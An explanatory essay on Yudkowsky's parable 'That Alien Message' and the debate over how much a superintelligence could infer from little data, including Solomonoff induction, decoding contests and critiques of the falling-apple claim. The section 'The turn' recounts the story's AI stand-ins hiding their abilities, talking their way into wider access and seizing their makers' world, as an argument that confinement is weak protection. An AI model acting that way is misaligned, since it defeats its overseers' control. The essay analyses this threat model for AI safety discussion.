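# "That Alien Message": Yudkowsky's parable about how much a superintelligence could infer from little data

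## What happens in the story, and what is it meant to show?

*That Alien Message* is a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and its dangers, who published it as a blog post on 22 May 2008. In the story, a civilization of very able humans receives a few crude images from outside its universe, one every ten years. The humans use these to work out the physics of the world that sent them and, much later, the psychology of the senders. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that a superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human one, could understand its surroundings from much less evidence than readers expect. He also argues that restricting what it sees and says would be weak protection against it.

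The post is half fiction and half essay, and belongs to a long series on reasoning that readers now call the Sequences. Yudkowsky tells part of the story, stops to draw a moral, and then continues to an ending that changes what the story was about.

### The flickering stars

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale, so one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, rather than one in a million. One night, stars begin to change, one every 1,005 milliseconds, each becoming either brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. The stars are scattered around the galaxy, but the light from the changes reaches Earth in perfect sequence. Telescopes in high orbit find the timing less exact, so whatever is causing the changes is targeting Earth. Because each star either brightens or dims, people record the sequence as binary digits, or bits. A few careful thinkers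 object that calling it a "message" assumes a great deal about the cause.

The analysts first notice that the sequence is redundant. Of the first 16 bits, 12 are bright. The second run of 32 bits differs from the first in only 7 places, whereas two random runs would differ in about 16. Some 8-bit patterns turn up more often than others, but only if the analysts divide each 32-bit run into quarters, counting from its first bit. After nearly five hours, at bit 16,385, the sequence roughly starts to repeat. That is one bit after 512 × 32. A picture sent row by row would repeat in this way, because a cell in a picture usually resembles the cell above it. So the analysts suppose that each row has 512 cells of 32 bits, and guess that the four groups of 8 bits in each cell represent four primary colours.

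The data fit the guess about colours poorly. In an ordinary picture on a symmetrical grid, only the distance between two cells should affect how alike they are, but here neighbours along a row are more alike, on average, than neighbours in a column. The "colours" also help to predict which cells depend on which, so they describe more than a surface's appearance. Someone finds an odd but regular way of reading 8 bits as a whole number between −64 and 191 that makes neighbouring cells as similar as possible, and it still works on later bits. All this happens before the frame (one complete image) has fully arrived. When the stars stop flickering, after about a month and a half, the humans have 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte.

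After years of work, two theories remain. In one, the frame is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another, onto a flat grid, much as a photograph flattens a room. In the other, the frame encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. To guard against theories that only fit data already seen, the humans occasionally show the first 32 rows to brilliant students who have never looked at the data and ask them to predict the other 224. The students arrive at the same two theories and do no better. More complicated models fit the whole frame closely, but everyone regards them as probably worthless.

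Ten years later a second frame arrives. Within the first 128 bits, it is clear that the frame looks nothing like the next state of any of the leading automata, and that it does fit small movements of objects in the 3+2-dimensional space. Those bits cover four of the frame's 131,072 cells and take about two minutes of flickering to arrive. Four cells are enough to refute a theory that predicts the next frame exactly, but they are much weaker evidence for a theory that predicts only small changes. In the story, too, the main work on the laws of motion comes afterwards.

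From there the frames do what successive measurements do in elementary mechanics. One frame gives positions, and two give velocities. Acceleration takes three: if an object stands at 0, 1 and 4 in successive frames, it has moved by 1 and then by 3, and the difference between those two steps, 2, measures its acceleration. No pair of frames contains that number. Accordingly the third frame forces a major revision of the physicists' best theory. The fourth would show whether accelerations themselves change in some way that matters, and it adds little. The fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as predicted. (Yudkowsky also stipulates that computing hardware melts whenever anyone tries to build a powerful AI, which keeps humans at the work for the seventy years.)

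### Einstein, the apple and the odds

Yudkowsky then interrupts the story to give its moral, that even Einstein "did not come within a million light-years" of using sensory data efficiently. His post of the day before, *Einstein's Speed*, had presented Einstein as a model of reasoning well from little evidence. When Einstein devised general relativity, his theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, he had almost no observations to support it apart from a small anomaly in the orbit of Mercury. Yudkowsky believes that Einstein used even this only as a final check, and was guided by the other laws of physics, from which he had learned what a law of nature tends to look like. But Einstein had earlier spent more than two years on incorrect field equations, which he gave up partly because they failed to account for Mercury's orbit. Still, few people have inferred so much from so little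 evidence, and *That Alien Message* places even his achievement near the bottom of the scale of efficiency.

People remember the post for its next claim, which is about a "Bayesian superintelligence", Yudkowsky's term for a mind far above human level that reasons close to the Bayesian ideal. With only a webcam, it "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis", he writes, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". He immediately adds that this is "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but one under direct consideration, and that a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* reprints a LessWrong wiki summary that makes a weaker claim, which one can accept while rejecting Yudkowsky's: a huge team of physicists and cryptographers gets something on the order of Galileo's law of falling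 bodies from a frame or two.

The qualification makes sense only with some Bayesian vocabulary. A hypothesis is a candidate account of what produced the data. Its prior is the probability one gives it before seeing them. Bayesian updating means raising or lowering the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicted what then happened. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, writes the rule for two rival hypotheses as a multiplication:

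posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Suppose you think a coin is a thousand times more likely to be fair than two-headed. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair one does so half the time, so each head doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed, which is one bit of evidence. Ten heads in a row multiply the odds by 1,024 and bring you to about even. Twenty bring you to about 1,049 to 1 in favour of the two-headed coin. In *Hempel's Joke*, Lynn starts the same comparison from equal priors, so the same twenty heads lead to odds of more than a million to one.

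Choosing between two known hypotheses is easy. It is harder to find the right hypothesis in the first place. In an earlier post, *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky points out that picking one answer out of a hundred million takes at least 27 bits of evidence, because 27 doublings are the first to exceed that number. Anyone who can name the correct theory, other than by luck, must already have most of the evidence needed to support it. So the apple claim is strong even with its qualification. Newton's theory may still be ahead after three frames, but general relativity has to stand out from an enormous number of other possible laws.

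Yudkowsky thinks this is feasible because much of the preparation needs no data. Riemann, for example, worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein needed it. Yudkowsky argues that mathematicians would have invented projections even if they had never seen a three-dimensional scene flattened onto a grid, and would have arrived at calculus through optimization problems if they had never seen anything accelerate. On this view, a good mathematician already has the necessary structures and uses the frames mainly to choose among them.

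### The turn

The story resumes millennia later. The humans now have enough frames to see creatures with tentacles moving objects and making signs, and they realise that the creatures are trying to teach them the word "rock". Because the senders have so badly underestimated them, the humans conclude that the senders are not very bright. They are also fairly sure by now that their universe is a simulation running on one of the senders' computers. Over an immense stretch of their own time, but only a few days of the senders', the humans learn how the senders think, hide their own abilities, talk their way into wider access and take control of the outer world before anyone there suspects anything.

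The humans in the story stand for the AI, and the slow, dull aliens stand for us. One early reader asked whether this was the point, and another confirmed in the comments that the story was a parable about AI safety research. A third added that the humans have only a fraction of the intelligence and speed of the machine they represent. Several readers said the ending surprised them. Yudkowsky presumably wanted this, since a reader who has been solving the puzzle with the humans has been on the AI's side throughout. He also has the aliens make a claim he says he hears from real people, that there is a limit to how much information one can extract from sensory data.

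Other readers thought of Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice* (1968), which starts from nearly the same situation but ends in the opposite way. In Lem's book, a secret American project tries to decode a neutrino signal from the sky. According to the astrophysicist Ćirković (2021) in *Voice of the (SF) Master*, the effort mostly fails, and the scientists cannot even be sure that the signal isn't a natural phenomenon. Because Lem's signal repeats every 416 hours, his scientists never receive new data that could rule out half of their theories, whereas Yudkowsky's humans receive a new frame every decade.

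*Crystal Nights* (Egan, 2008), published one month before Yudkowsky's post, is a closer parallel. In it, a billionaire breeds intelligent creatures inside a very fast computer. He tells one of them that he built their world, and he gives them an apparatus for experiments on real matter, with lasers, samples of every stable element and a microscope with fifty thousand movable tips. By the evening of the first day they know about as much particle physics as we do, and soon they leave for a universe of their own. They do this by experiment, with instruments that Yudkowsky's humans lack. The billionaire's staff cannot work out the creatures' language from records alone, even though they have complete records of the creatures' brains.

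The fiction writer Alicorn expanded the parable into a novelette, *Starwink*, which appeared on LessWrong in May 2020. Rational Animations released an animated film, *That Alien Message*, in 2024. Arthur Frost adapted the story for the script, leaving out the webcam and the apple, and Yudkowsky reviewed it.

### The argument in five steps

Without the plot, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. The limit on what data can reveal lies far above human performance.
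2. A faster and abler reasoner would get much closer to that limit than people do.
3. The data an AI receives carry traces of the laws and the minds behind them.
4. So it would learn far more from those data than its makers expect.
5. So narrowing its contact with the world is weak protection.

Yudkowsky argues at length only for the claim about the limit. He grants that a limit exists, but objects that people hear the word "bounded" and imagine a bound of some familiar size. A supernova's power is bounded too, he points out, and a fireproof suit would not protect you from it. His measure of the limit is Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. He is more cautious than his admirers sometimes are about how near a real mind could come to that ideal. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a Bayesian superintelligence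 will never come "remotely close" to efficient use of what it senses. This is consistent with the second step, since a mind could be far better than Einstein and still nowhere near the limit, but it leaves open how much better.

The rest of the argument relies mostly on the plot to persuade, and the third step combines inferring physics with inferring psychology, which may differ a lot in difficulty. In 2008 one reader doubted that an AI could deduce human psychology from a video of a falling rock, because any number of species might have filmed it. Another replied that the video might reveal the strength of gravity, the density of the air, the construction of the camera and the colours that its makers can see. The first reader granted some of this but answered that such facts still fit a wide range of psychologies. The story partly supports him, since its humans have a working theory of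 physics after seven frames but begin to guess at the senders' minds only after millennia of watching them act.

They also have a whole planet of scientists, ten years for each frame, and the experience of growing up in a physical world of their own, with its own mathematics and experiments. One commenter objected that an AI that had seen only a couple of frames would have no such world to compare them with. That objection applies to an AI that starts from nothing, but it is much weaker against one that has read what humans have written. Such an AI would not have to infer our psychology from pictures of rocks.

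The last step takes more than inference. Even if Yudkowsky's humans had understood their makers perfectly, they could have remained where they were if the makers hadn't taught them how to signal back and then agreed to give them more.

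## How much could anyone learn from a few million bits?

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the claims that the limit on what data can reveal is far above human performance, and that a faster and more capable reasoner would get much closer to it. Judging these claims requires knowing what the limit is. *That Alien Message* grants three uncontroversial restrictions.

On average, a new bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Suppose that hypotheses with 90 percent of your probability predict that the next star will brighten, and the rest predict that it will dim. You then have a 90 percent chance of discarding 10 percent of your probability and a 10 percent chance of discarding 90 percent. A surprising bit can therefore eliminate far more than half, but the average here is only 18 percent, and it reaches 50 percent only when your probability is split evenly between the two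 predictions.

A redundant message also carries no more information than its compressed form. In the story's first frame, the second run of 32 bits differs from the first in 7 places. If all neighbouring cells differed at that rate, the frame could be compressed from 4.2 million bits to about 3.2 million, and any further pattern would allow more compression. Finally, a bit carries no information about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across all the worlds you think possible.

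Even with these restrictions, 30 bits can pick one hypothesis out of a billion equally likely ones if each bit halves the number remaining. A reader commenting on the story asked how much more data a less efficient reasoner would need. One who rules out a quarter of the remaining hypotheses with each bit needs about 72 bits, and one who rules out a thousandth needs about 20,700, which is still only half a percent of one frame. So if you already have a list of hypotheses and can work out what each one predicts, you won't run out of data even if you reason very inefficiently.

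### The ideal reasoner

Yudkowsky's yardstick is Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents it as Bayesian updating with an infinite class of "experts", one for every computable way in which the data could arise. Each hypothesis is a program that gives probabilities for the next bit. If the shortest such program is K bits long, the hypothesis gets a prior of 2^(−K), so each extra bit of program halves its weight. The reasoner predicts with the weighted average of all the hypotheses, sees what happens, updates and goes on. (K depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed amount.)

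Some such preference is unavoidable. If every possible data set were equally likely, past observations would be no guide to future ones, and no method of learning would beat any other on average. The treatise's answer is that our world is plainly full of structure, which is an assumption, though one that is hard to do without.

In return, the ideal reasoner gets a guarantee. Take the gap between its probability for each bit and the probability that someone who knew the true hypothesis would give, square it, and add up the squares over an endless sequence. The expected total is limited:

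total expected squared error ≤ K × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 K

*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity. For K = 1,000, the total is at most 693, however long the sequence is.

The reason is easiest to see when the true hypothesis predicts every bit with certainty. The weights of all hypotheses initially add up to at most 1, and the true hypothesis starts with 2^(−1,000) and never loses any. Each time the reasoner predicts the wrong bit, at least half of the remaining weight was on that bit and is lost. After a thousand mistakes, only the true hypothesis's weight would remain, so the reasoner can never make more than a thousand. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* likewise gives a number of errors on the order of K.

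The same arithmetic shows how much evidence a 1,000-bit hypothesis needs. Against a single 900-bit rival, it starts at odds of 1 to 2^100. Its odds double with each bit that it predicts with certainty and the rival treats as a coin toss, so 100 such bits make the two equally likely. The prior probabilities of all its rivals add up to less than 1. If those rivals do no better than coin tosses, 1,000 bits make the hypothesis at least as likely as all of them combined, and ten more make it about a thousand times as likely. In the story, the stars deliver 1,010 bits in 17 minutes, before they finish the 32nd of the frame's 131,072 cells.

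Now take a rival of 1,020 bits that predicts exactly the same data. The likelihood ratio is 1 for every bit, so the odds stay at 2^20, about a million to one in favour of the shorter program, through all four million bits. If the longer program is the true one, the ideal reasoner will go on believing the wrong account without ever making a bad prediction because of it. This is called underdetermination, and the error bound, which covers only predictions, doesn't address it.

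Describing a real picture also takes much more than the laws of nature. No 1,000-bit program could print an ordinary photograph, because it would also have to specify where everything stood, how the light fell and what noise the sensor added. A law of nature is worth including in such a description if it shortens the rest by more than its own length.

### Objections from the comments

One reader extended the objection that the humans have a world of their own to compare the frames with, arguing that Einstein's mind on a fast computer, with one frame to look at every decade, would go mad. Yudkowsky answers that mathematics supplies projections and calculus without such experience. Solomonoff induction lets us measure the missing experience in bits. If experience lets you describe in 200 bits a theory that would take a novice 1,000, an ideal novice needs 800 more bits of evidence, or about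 thirteen minutes of flickering. But experience also gives a real mind some idea of where to look, which the ideal reasoner never needs.

That matters because searching takes so much computation. A machine that had tested a billion billion programs every second since the Big Bang would still not have finished the 118-bit ones. Solomonoff induction is even more demanding, since no computer can carry it out exactly. The treatise names this, along with the difficulty of approximating it, as the major issue. One reader asked for a proof of concept in which a limited, computable version of the method would be given three frames of a ball, to see whether it produced anything like modern physics. The reply was that any AI able to do this would already be too dangerous to test this way. The reader objected that the request was for small search programs, not a full AI, and nobody in the thread reported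 trying one.

I think this is the strongest of the objections, because a high limit doesn't mean that anything can get near it. But people don't solve puzzles by searching blindly. The analysts in the story first find the length of a row, which they can confirm on its own, then how the numbers are coded, then the geometry. Ten guesses of 12 bits each, checked separately, take at most about 41,000 trials. A single guess of 120 bits, checked only at the end, could take more than 10^36. A more capable reasoner can therefore do far better on problems that can be split into separately checkable parts, but may gain little on other problems.

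Another reader complained that the story treats pieces of information as independent when successive frames mostly repeat one another. The reply was that the story allows for this, since its fourth frame adds little to the third. A different commenter noticed how much the frames repeat. A million years pass before the aliens explain how to signal back, which at ten years a frame means 100,000 frames, or about 52 gigabytes. By that reader's reckoning, the humans learn little more from them than the sign for "rock". In the story, the humans infer the laws of motion from little data but need a great deal more for the rest.

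Solomonoff induction also assumes that some computable hypothesis is true, which one reader called a "whopping assumption". The same reader argued that an uncomputable world would look, to minds that can only compute, like a computable one with real randomness in it. If so, the assumption's failure would do limited harm, because a reasoner who mistook the uncomputable part for chance could still predict whatever a computer could predict. Another commenter answered that a confined AI would be trying to infer our own universe, which is computable as far as present science needs.

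A related worry is that the outer world might be computable but take too much computation to simulate. One reader argued that because the aliens' physics allows far more powerful computers than the humans can build, the humans could never work out how alien proteins fold. Others replied that the proteins might not use all that power, and that we infer plenty about our own universe without being able to simulate it. These replies are more convincing about inferring the laws of physics than about the end of the story, where the humans solve the alien equivalent of protein folding in about a century. The objection mostly doesn't apply to an AI on Earth, since its computers run on the same physics as everything it studies.

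### Files without labels

In June 2022, LessWrong users argued about whether anyone could do something like this with a real file. *Eavesdropping on Aliens* quotes a fairly precise claim by one of them, faul_sname. It concerned any unlabelled file of more than a million bytes that an ordinary tool can compress to under half its size but no known tool can compress to under a tenth. Given time, faul_sname expected to write a program that reproduced the file and, together with its data, took up less space than the ordinary compressed version. The program would also reveal a good deal about the file's structure, but faul_sname did not claim it would reveal the file's full history.

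A sceptic answered with the example of a megabyte of readings from some machine. You might notice that every twentieth byte begins a four-byte number that changes slowly, and use this to compress the file. But you still wouldn't know whether the number is a distance in metres, a raw count that needs a calibration table, or two temperatures side by side. A simpler example from the exchange is a file of 1,209,600 zeros, which records the pressure at the Hubble Space Telescope once a second for two weeks. The same file could hold half as many readings from each of two sensors, in any of several units. All these interpretations fit the zeros, so no amount of intelligence could choose between them from the file alone.

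The sceptic also thought that there would be too many possible formats to search. There are 1,953 ways to divide 64 bits among three colour channels, 39,711 for four and 595,665 for five. The reply was that most of these are absurd and that a sensible person would start with the likely ones. The sceptic also pointed out that people who decode unknown formats for a living can usually feed known values into the software and watch how its output changes. The humans in the story can't do anything like that until the aliens tell them how to signal back.

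Another user then set a contest to get some experimental evidence. Entrants had to find a short program that generated a file of 2,095 64-bit numbers, about a thirtieth the size of one of Yudkowsky's frames. The rule that generated the file starts with the list 1.3, 2.1, −0.5 and reads it from the left. The next two unread numbers are called a and b.

- If both are between −2 and 2, add ab + 1, a − b and b − a to the end of the list, and move on two places.
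- Otherwise, add a/2 to the end and move on one place.

Since 2.1 is too large, the first two steps add 0.65 and 1.05. Then −0.5 and 0.65 give 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15, and so on for a thousand steps.

The participants finished in two days, though the organiser had allowed two weeks. They noticed a pattern that repeated every eight bytes and tried reading each group as a floating-point number, the standard way for computers to store decimals. All the values then fell between −4 and 4.2. Pairs such as −1.15 and 1.15 kept turning up, and some numbers were half of earlier ones. The participants could confirm each clue before they needed the next, and one of them worked out the rest and posted a short program whose output matched the file exactly.

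The organiser counted the result as a point for intelligence but admitted that the puzzle had been too easy. The encoding was a familiar human one, and the file contained every number the process had produced, whereas a frame of video shows only a small part of a larger world. The organiser added that it would be trivial to make such a puzzle nearly impossible by using the output of a cryptographic random number generator. Such a generator shows how far the ideal reasoner is from a real one. It can be a short program, so Solomonoff induction would soon predict its output, but it is designed to be unpredictable to anyone with an ordinary computer.

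A harder sequel soon followed. *Challenge* offered a file from a program about as long as the solution to the first contest. The program used only whole-number arithmetic, simple logic and lists, but took nearly ten minutes to run. Its creator said they would be "shocked" if anyone solved it, and by May 2024 nobody had posted a solution there. The two programs would have similar priors under Solomonoff induction, but the creator said the first file differed in that each number depended in a simple way on two earlier ones, and people could easily see where each number began and ended. The lack of a solution fits the idea that a short program can be very hard to find. It doesn't prove much, though, since one reader thought people had already used up their interest on the first contest, and we can't infer anything from it about a superintelligence.

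The sceptic, disappointed by the first contest's plain encoding, made the file for *Eavesdropping on Aliens*, 16.8 million bits that aliens had supposedly broadcast by accident. A user called Mateon1 saw that the bits fell into groups of seven, displayed them as shades of grey, and within an hour and a half recognised a photograph of bismuth crystals, which form rainbow-coloured steps. Mateon1 then found that one bit in each seven was an error check, every pixel had 24 bits, a mosaic of colour filters lay over the picture, and the sceptic had added random noise within a definite range.

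The sceptic admitted to a crucial mistake in not expecting a picture to show up before anyone had decoded the format correctly, and faul_sname took back the claim to be able to beat the best general compression programs. Mateon1 did narrowly beat them, using knowledge of the format to reduce the file to 712,439 bytes without its headers, compared with 760,584 for the best general program on the original. At least 465,255 of Mateon1's bytes encoded random noise, which carries no information about bismuth or anything else.

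Mateon1 recognised bismuth because people on Earth photograph it, and an image search turned up a larger, slightly cropped version of the same stock photo. The solution contained no model of the crystal's shape or physics. According to faul_sname, someone who knew more physics might learn something about the light source from the colours of the metal's oxide layer, but nobody tried. The solver worked out the structure from the file but relied on existing knowledge of the world to interpret it.

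### Messages that someone wanted us to understand

Senders can make a message much easier to decode. In 1974, astronomers at Arecibo in Puerto Rico broadcast a picture of 1,679 bits, a number that is the product of the primes 23 and 73. According to Science News, the picture looks like a random mess at any width other than 23. For *Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009), Busch designed a message, and Reddick decoded it accurately without having seen the scheme.

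*Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (Heller, 2017) describes a larger test, with a message of 1,902,341 bits, a little under half of one of Yudkowsky's frames. The message began with a border that showed the size of a page, followed by numbers in ascending order, a list of primes, and then pictures. Heller posted it online on 26 April 2016 and received the first solutions the next day. By early June there were 66 correct solutions, about half of them fully independent. Heller gave sizes in a unit built from constants of nature, and solvers could check it against the wavelength of the supposed radio signal, which they knew from outside the message. Heller concedes that a truly blind test is impossible on Earth, because sender and receivers share so much. In an earlier attempt, the astronomer Frank Drake sent a coded picture to nine colleagues,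 and only one replied, with a coded picture of an olive in a Martini glass.

"A Sign in Space" gave its audience less help. The artist Daniela de Paulis designed a message with a small group of astronomers and computer scientists, and in May 2023 a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted it to Earth. According to the European Space Agency's *To Mars and back*, an online community of 5,000 people extracted the message from the raw radio signal in ten days. It appeared as white dots scattered on a black background, and they called it the starmap. They proposed hundreds of interpretations, from braille to origami, but did not find the solution for a year.

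On 7 June 2024, Ken Chaffin, a retired software developer, and his daughter Keli sent in the answer. DePaulis reproduces Ken Chaffin's explanation in *A Sign in Space Message Decoded*. It says that the dots are the starting state of a cellular automaton, the kind of theory that Yudkowsky's humans have to give up. The automaton's rule divides the grid into blocks of two by two cells and rotates any block that contains a single dot. After 6,625 steps, the dots form diagrams of five amino acids for about a tenth of a second, with clusters of 1, 6, 7 and 8 pixels for hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. Those are the elements' atomic numbers, so this part of the meaning does rest on something any chemist anywhere might know.

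It is still unclear what the amino acids are meant to convey. The rule also runs backwards, so the message could show scattered points assembling into molecules or molecules falling apart. Both readings fit every dot, and a cleverer decoder would be no better able to choose between them. De Paulis told the Texas television station KVIA that people might never agree on an exact meaning, and the designers have no plans to confirm one soon.

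## Could a superintelligence find general relativity by watching an apple fall?

Someone watching a falling apple gets no help from a sender, unlike the recipients of those messages. Yudkowsky still expects a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam to be considering general relativity by the third frame. This is his best-known example of the idea that the data an AI receives contain traces of the laws that produced them.

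The claim could mean only that general relativity is on the AI's list with a vast number of other theories, that it is probable enough for a sensible reasoner to prepare for its being true, or that the frames are enough to establish it. Yudkowsky rules out the third reading, since he expects the AI to favor Newtonian mechanics. But "under direct consideration" suggests more than the first, because a machine that lists every possible law will reach general relativity without seeing any frames.

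In 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the claim. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that an AI would assign Newton's law of gravity a high probability after seeing three frames of an apple, and general relativity a "decently high" probability after seeing one frame of an apple and one of grass. This is a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky wrote. titotal defends this reading by arguing that a monkey at a typewriter could also write down the equations, and that what matters is whether the frames give the AI knowledge it can use.

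### What the fall contains

Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second, and each pixel covers one millimetre at the apple's distance. An apple that starts from rest in the first frame has dropped 5.4 mm by the second frame and 21.8 mm by the third. It falls 10.9 mm farther in the second interval than in the first, which corresponds to an acceleration of 9.8 m/s². If each position may be wrong by half a pixel, the estimate may be wrong by as much as 1.8 m/s².

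So the AI has one rough estimate of an acceleration. It doesn't know that the acceleration is constant. Constant acceleration makes a graph of position against time a parabola, but a parabola can pass through any three positions. Only the fourth frame tests the idea, by checking the prediction

y₄ = y₁ − 3y₂ + 3y₃

where y₁ to y₄ are the positions in successive frames. Here the prediction is 49 mm, give or take 3.5 mm because of the pixels.

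General relativity predicts almost exactly the same fall as Newton's theory. Near the Earth's surface, the relativistic correction is at most about GM/(Rc²), or 7 parts in 10 billion, where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. Over a drop of 21.8 mm, that is about 0.015 nanometres, some 65 million times smaller than a pixel. Even a perfect camera would hardly help, because the AI doesn't know the strength of gravity in advance and would mistake nearly all of the correction for slightly stronger gravity.

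As titotal points out, the webcam can't even show that gravity weakens with distance. By Newton's law, the apple's acceleration grows by about 7 parts in a billion over those 21.8 mm. That is ten times the relativistic correction, but still far too small for the webcam to detect.

### The unseen Earth

Two apples dropped side by side attract each other, but far too weakly for a webcam to detect. The frames would show them falling in the same direction at the same rate, with no sign of attraction, which might even seem to count against Newton. Titotal's critique uses apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, but its figures for their motion are too small. Each apple would accelerate at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared and move 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds. Alone in empty space, they would meet after about 30 hours, not the five days the critique gives. Its conclusion still stands because,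 by its estimate, a gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times harder than the other apple pulls it.

To explain the fall by Newton's law, the AI has to suppose that something offscreen is about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in view. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground exerts a constant force on everything, that objects accelerate naturally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. One commenter found the unseen planet less far-fetched, arguing that anyone would imagine a world larger than the picture, and that the idea of planets follows easily once you think of masses attracting each other. The AI might come up with the idea that way, but the three frames are no better evidence for it than for a constant force.

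The spaceship is a better clue than the critique implies. Einstein started towards general relativity from the idea that someone in a closed, accelerating room could not tell its acceleration from gravity. Everything in such a room falls at the same rate whatever its mass, so seeing two apples of different masses fall together would be a hint, though seeing one fall would not. But an accelerating room doesn't require curved spacetime. The curvature shows up in how gravity varies from place to place. Two apples half a metre apart both fall towards the centre of the Earth, so their paths converge by about 80 nanometres over a drop of one metre, whereas in the spaceship they would stay parallel. The webcam would have to detect a difference 13,000 times smaller than one of its pixels.

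The evidence that convinced physicists came from special instruments. Astronomers needed very precise records to notice that Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives 38, a nineteenth-century figure). An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. They also photographed stars during a solar eclipse to check whether light grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds.

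### The rest of the picture

In 2022, the LessWrong user DragonGod doubted that a single frame holds enough bits to lead anyone to general relativity. An ordinary webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels holds about 7.4 million raw bits, far more than it takes to write down the equations, but few of those bits concern gravity. If the apple can be in any of 1,000 rows, its height takes about 10 bits to specify, and three heights take about 30. A law that predicted all three perfectly would shorten the description by at most 30 bits. Solomonoff induction wouldn't favor a law that takes hundreds of bits to write, because it would add more to the description than it saved.

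Several defenders of the claim therefore looked for evidence in the other millions of bits. Shadows reveal where the light comes from, drops of water on the apple bend it, and a lens bends different colours by different amounts. One commenter proposed going from such effects to Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, and from there to special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time without gravity. Physicists did take that route, but with measurements of electricity, magnetism and the speed of light. In reply, titotal said that the camera records only three numbers for each pixel, each the total light through a filter whose colour the AI doesn't know, and that nobody can reconstruct a spectrum from them.

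The bent blade of grass has a similar problem. Its shape depends on the ratio of its weight to its stiffness, so a picture of the blade isn't enough to determine gravity and stiffness separately. A blade twice as stiff under twice the gravity would bend the same way.

The critique includes two sample pictures, one of an apple and one of grass, and reveals at the end that both were generated by software that used neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A superintelligence that deduced general relativity from this apple's motion would have been wrong about the apple. Commenters made the good point that someone created the pictures in a universe that can produce artists and computers, and the AI can reason about that universe too. But then the AI is relying on assumptions about where pictures come from, and hardly at all on the fall itself.

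### How far mathematics could go

Yudkowsky relies less on the pictures than on the mathematics a superintelligence could do beforehand, and symmetry arguments support him here. Physicists have known since about 1910 that if the laws of physics are the same everywhere, in every direction, and for everyone moving at a steady velocity, only two kinds of rule are possible for comparing the measurements of people in relative motion. These are Galileo's, which has no speed limit, and special relativity's, which has a finite one. An AI could work out both without a camera. It could also guess that gravity follows an inverse-square law, because an influence spreading evenly from a point in three dimensions is shared over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance.

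One commenter suggested that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind fluent in curved geometry. Its field equations fit on one line, and everyday observations that fit Newton's law also fit Einstein's. According to titotal, this argument leaves out what Einstein already had, including Maxwell's equations and the evidence that the speed of light is constant. Without them, the rules of special relativity are more complicated than Galileo's and explain nothing extra, since by the third frame the apple is moving at 0.65 metres per second, about 460 million times slower than light.

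These arguments make the modest version of Yudkowsky's claim believable. A mind that had explored the mathematics thoroughly could have general relativity on a fairly short list of candidate theories before it saw any frames. The frames would barely raise the theory's probability.

As with any real picture, most of the bits in a complete hypothesis would describe the camera and the scene rather than the laws of physics. One commenter therefore expected an ideal reasoner to prefer stranger laws that made the camera and scene easier to describe. Another replied that the basic laws plus about a megabyte of such description might be enough, and guessed that a gigabyte of video would settle the question. Neither commenter did the calculation. A gigabyte is about 36 seconds of raw footage from the webcam above, so even if the guess is right, the AI would need over a thousand frames.

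### Ideas that build on other ideas

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a post by a pseudonymous computer scientist, argues that even if three frames contained enough information to determine the law of gravity, a mind that knew nothing could not work it out quickly. The post distinguishes the "maximum inference", everything that follows from the data, from what a reasoner can reach with the ideas it already has. New ideas build on old ones, as exponentiation builds on multiplication. An AI that started with the right ideas built in would still have had to get them from somewhere.

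The post's example is finding the shortest route through a couple of hundred cities. The map contains the answer, but trying every route would take longer than the universe will last. This example partly works against the argument, because programs that discard whole groups of routes at once have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities. The post also concedes that hard problems like this one don't prove that learning has a similar limit.

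A reader offered the counterexample of AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules of chess or Go and taught itself to play better than any human. Another reader replied that it could do this because it generated huge amounts of good data by playing against itself. An AI watching an apple fall can likewise generate any amount of mathematics, but it can't generate observations of the outside world.

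### Watching and intervening

It is also hard to identify causes just by watching. Suppose two falling apples drift slightly together. They may be attracting each other, or they may be altering the airflow in a way that pushes them together, and a longer recording of the same scene would contain both effects. An experimenter can pump out the air, or double the mass of one apple and change nothing else. If the other apple's acceleration towards it then doubles, gravity becomes a much better explanation than air. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between metal balls in the 1790s. As titotal notes, he needed a 160 kg ball, a sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

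Still, people can learn a great deal without intervening. Newton couldn't move the Moon or the planets, but they orbit at different distances and speeds, so he could make the comparisons an experimenter would have arranged. Three frames of one apple don't allow such comparisons, and a few months of webcam footage of the night sky would be much more useful.

### AI systems that had more to work with

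Existing AI systems are far from the Bayesian ideal, so their failures can't refute Yudkowsky's claim. But testing them can show whether a system that predicts well also finds the law behind what it predicts.

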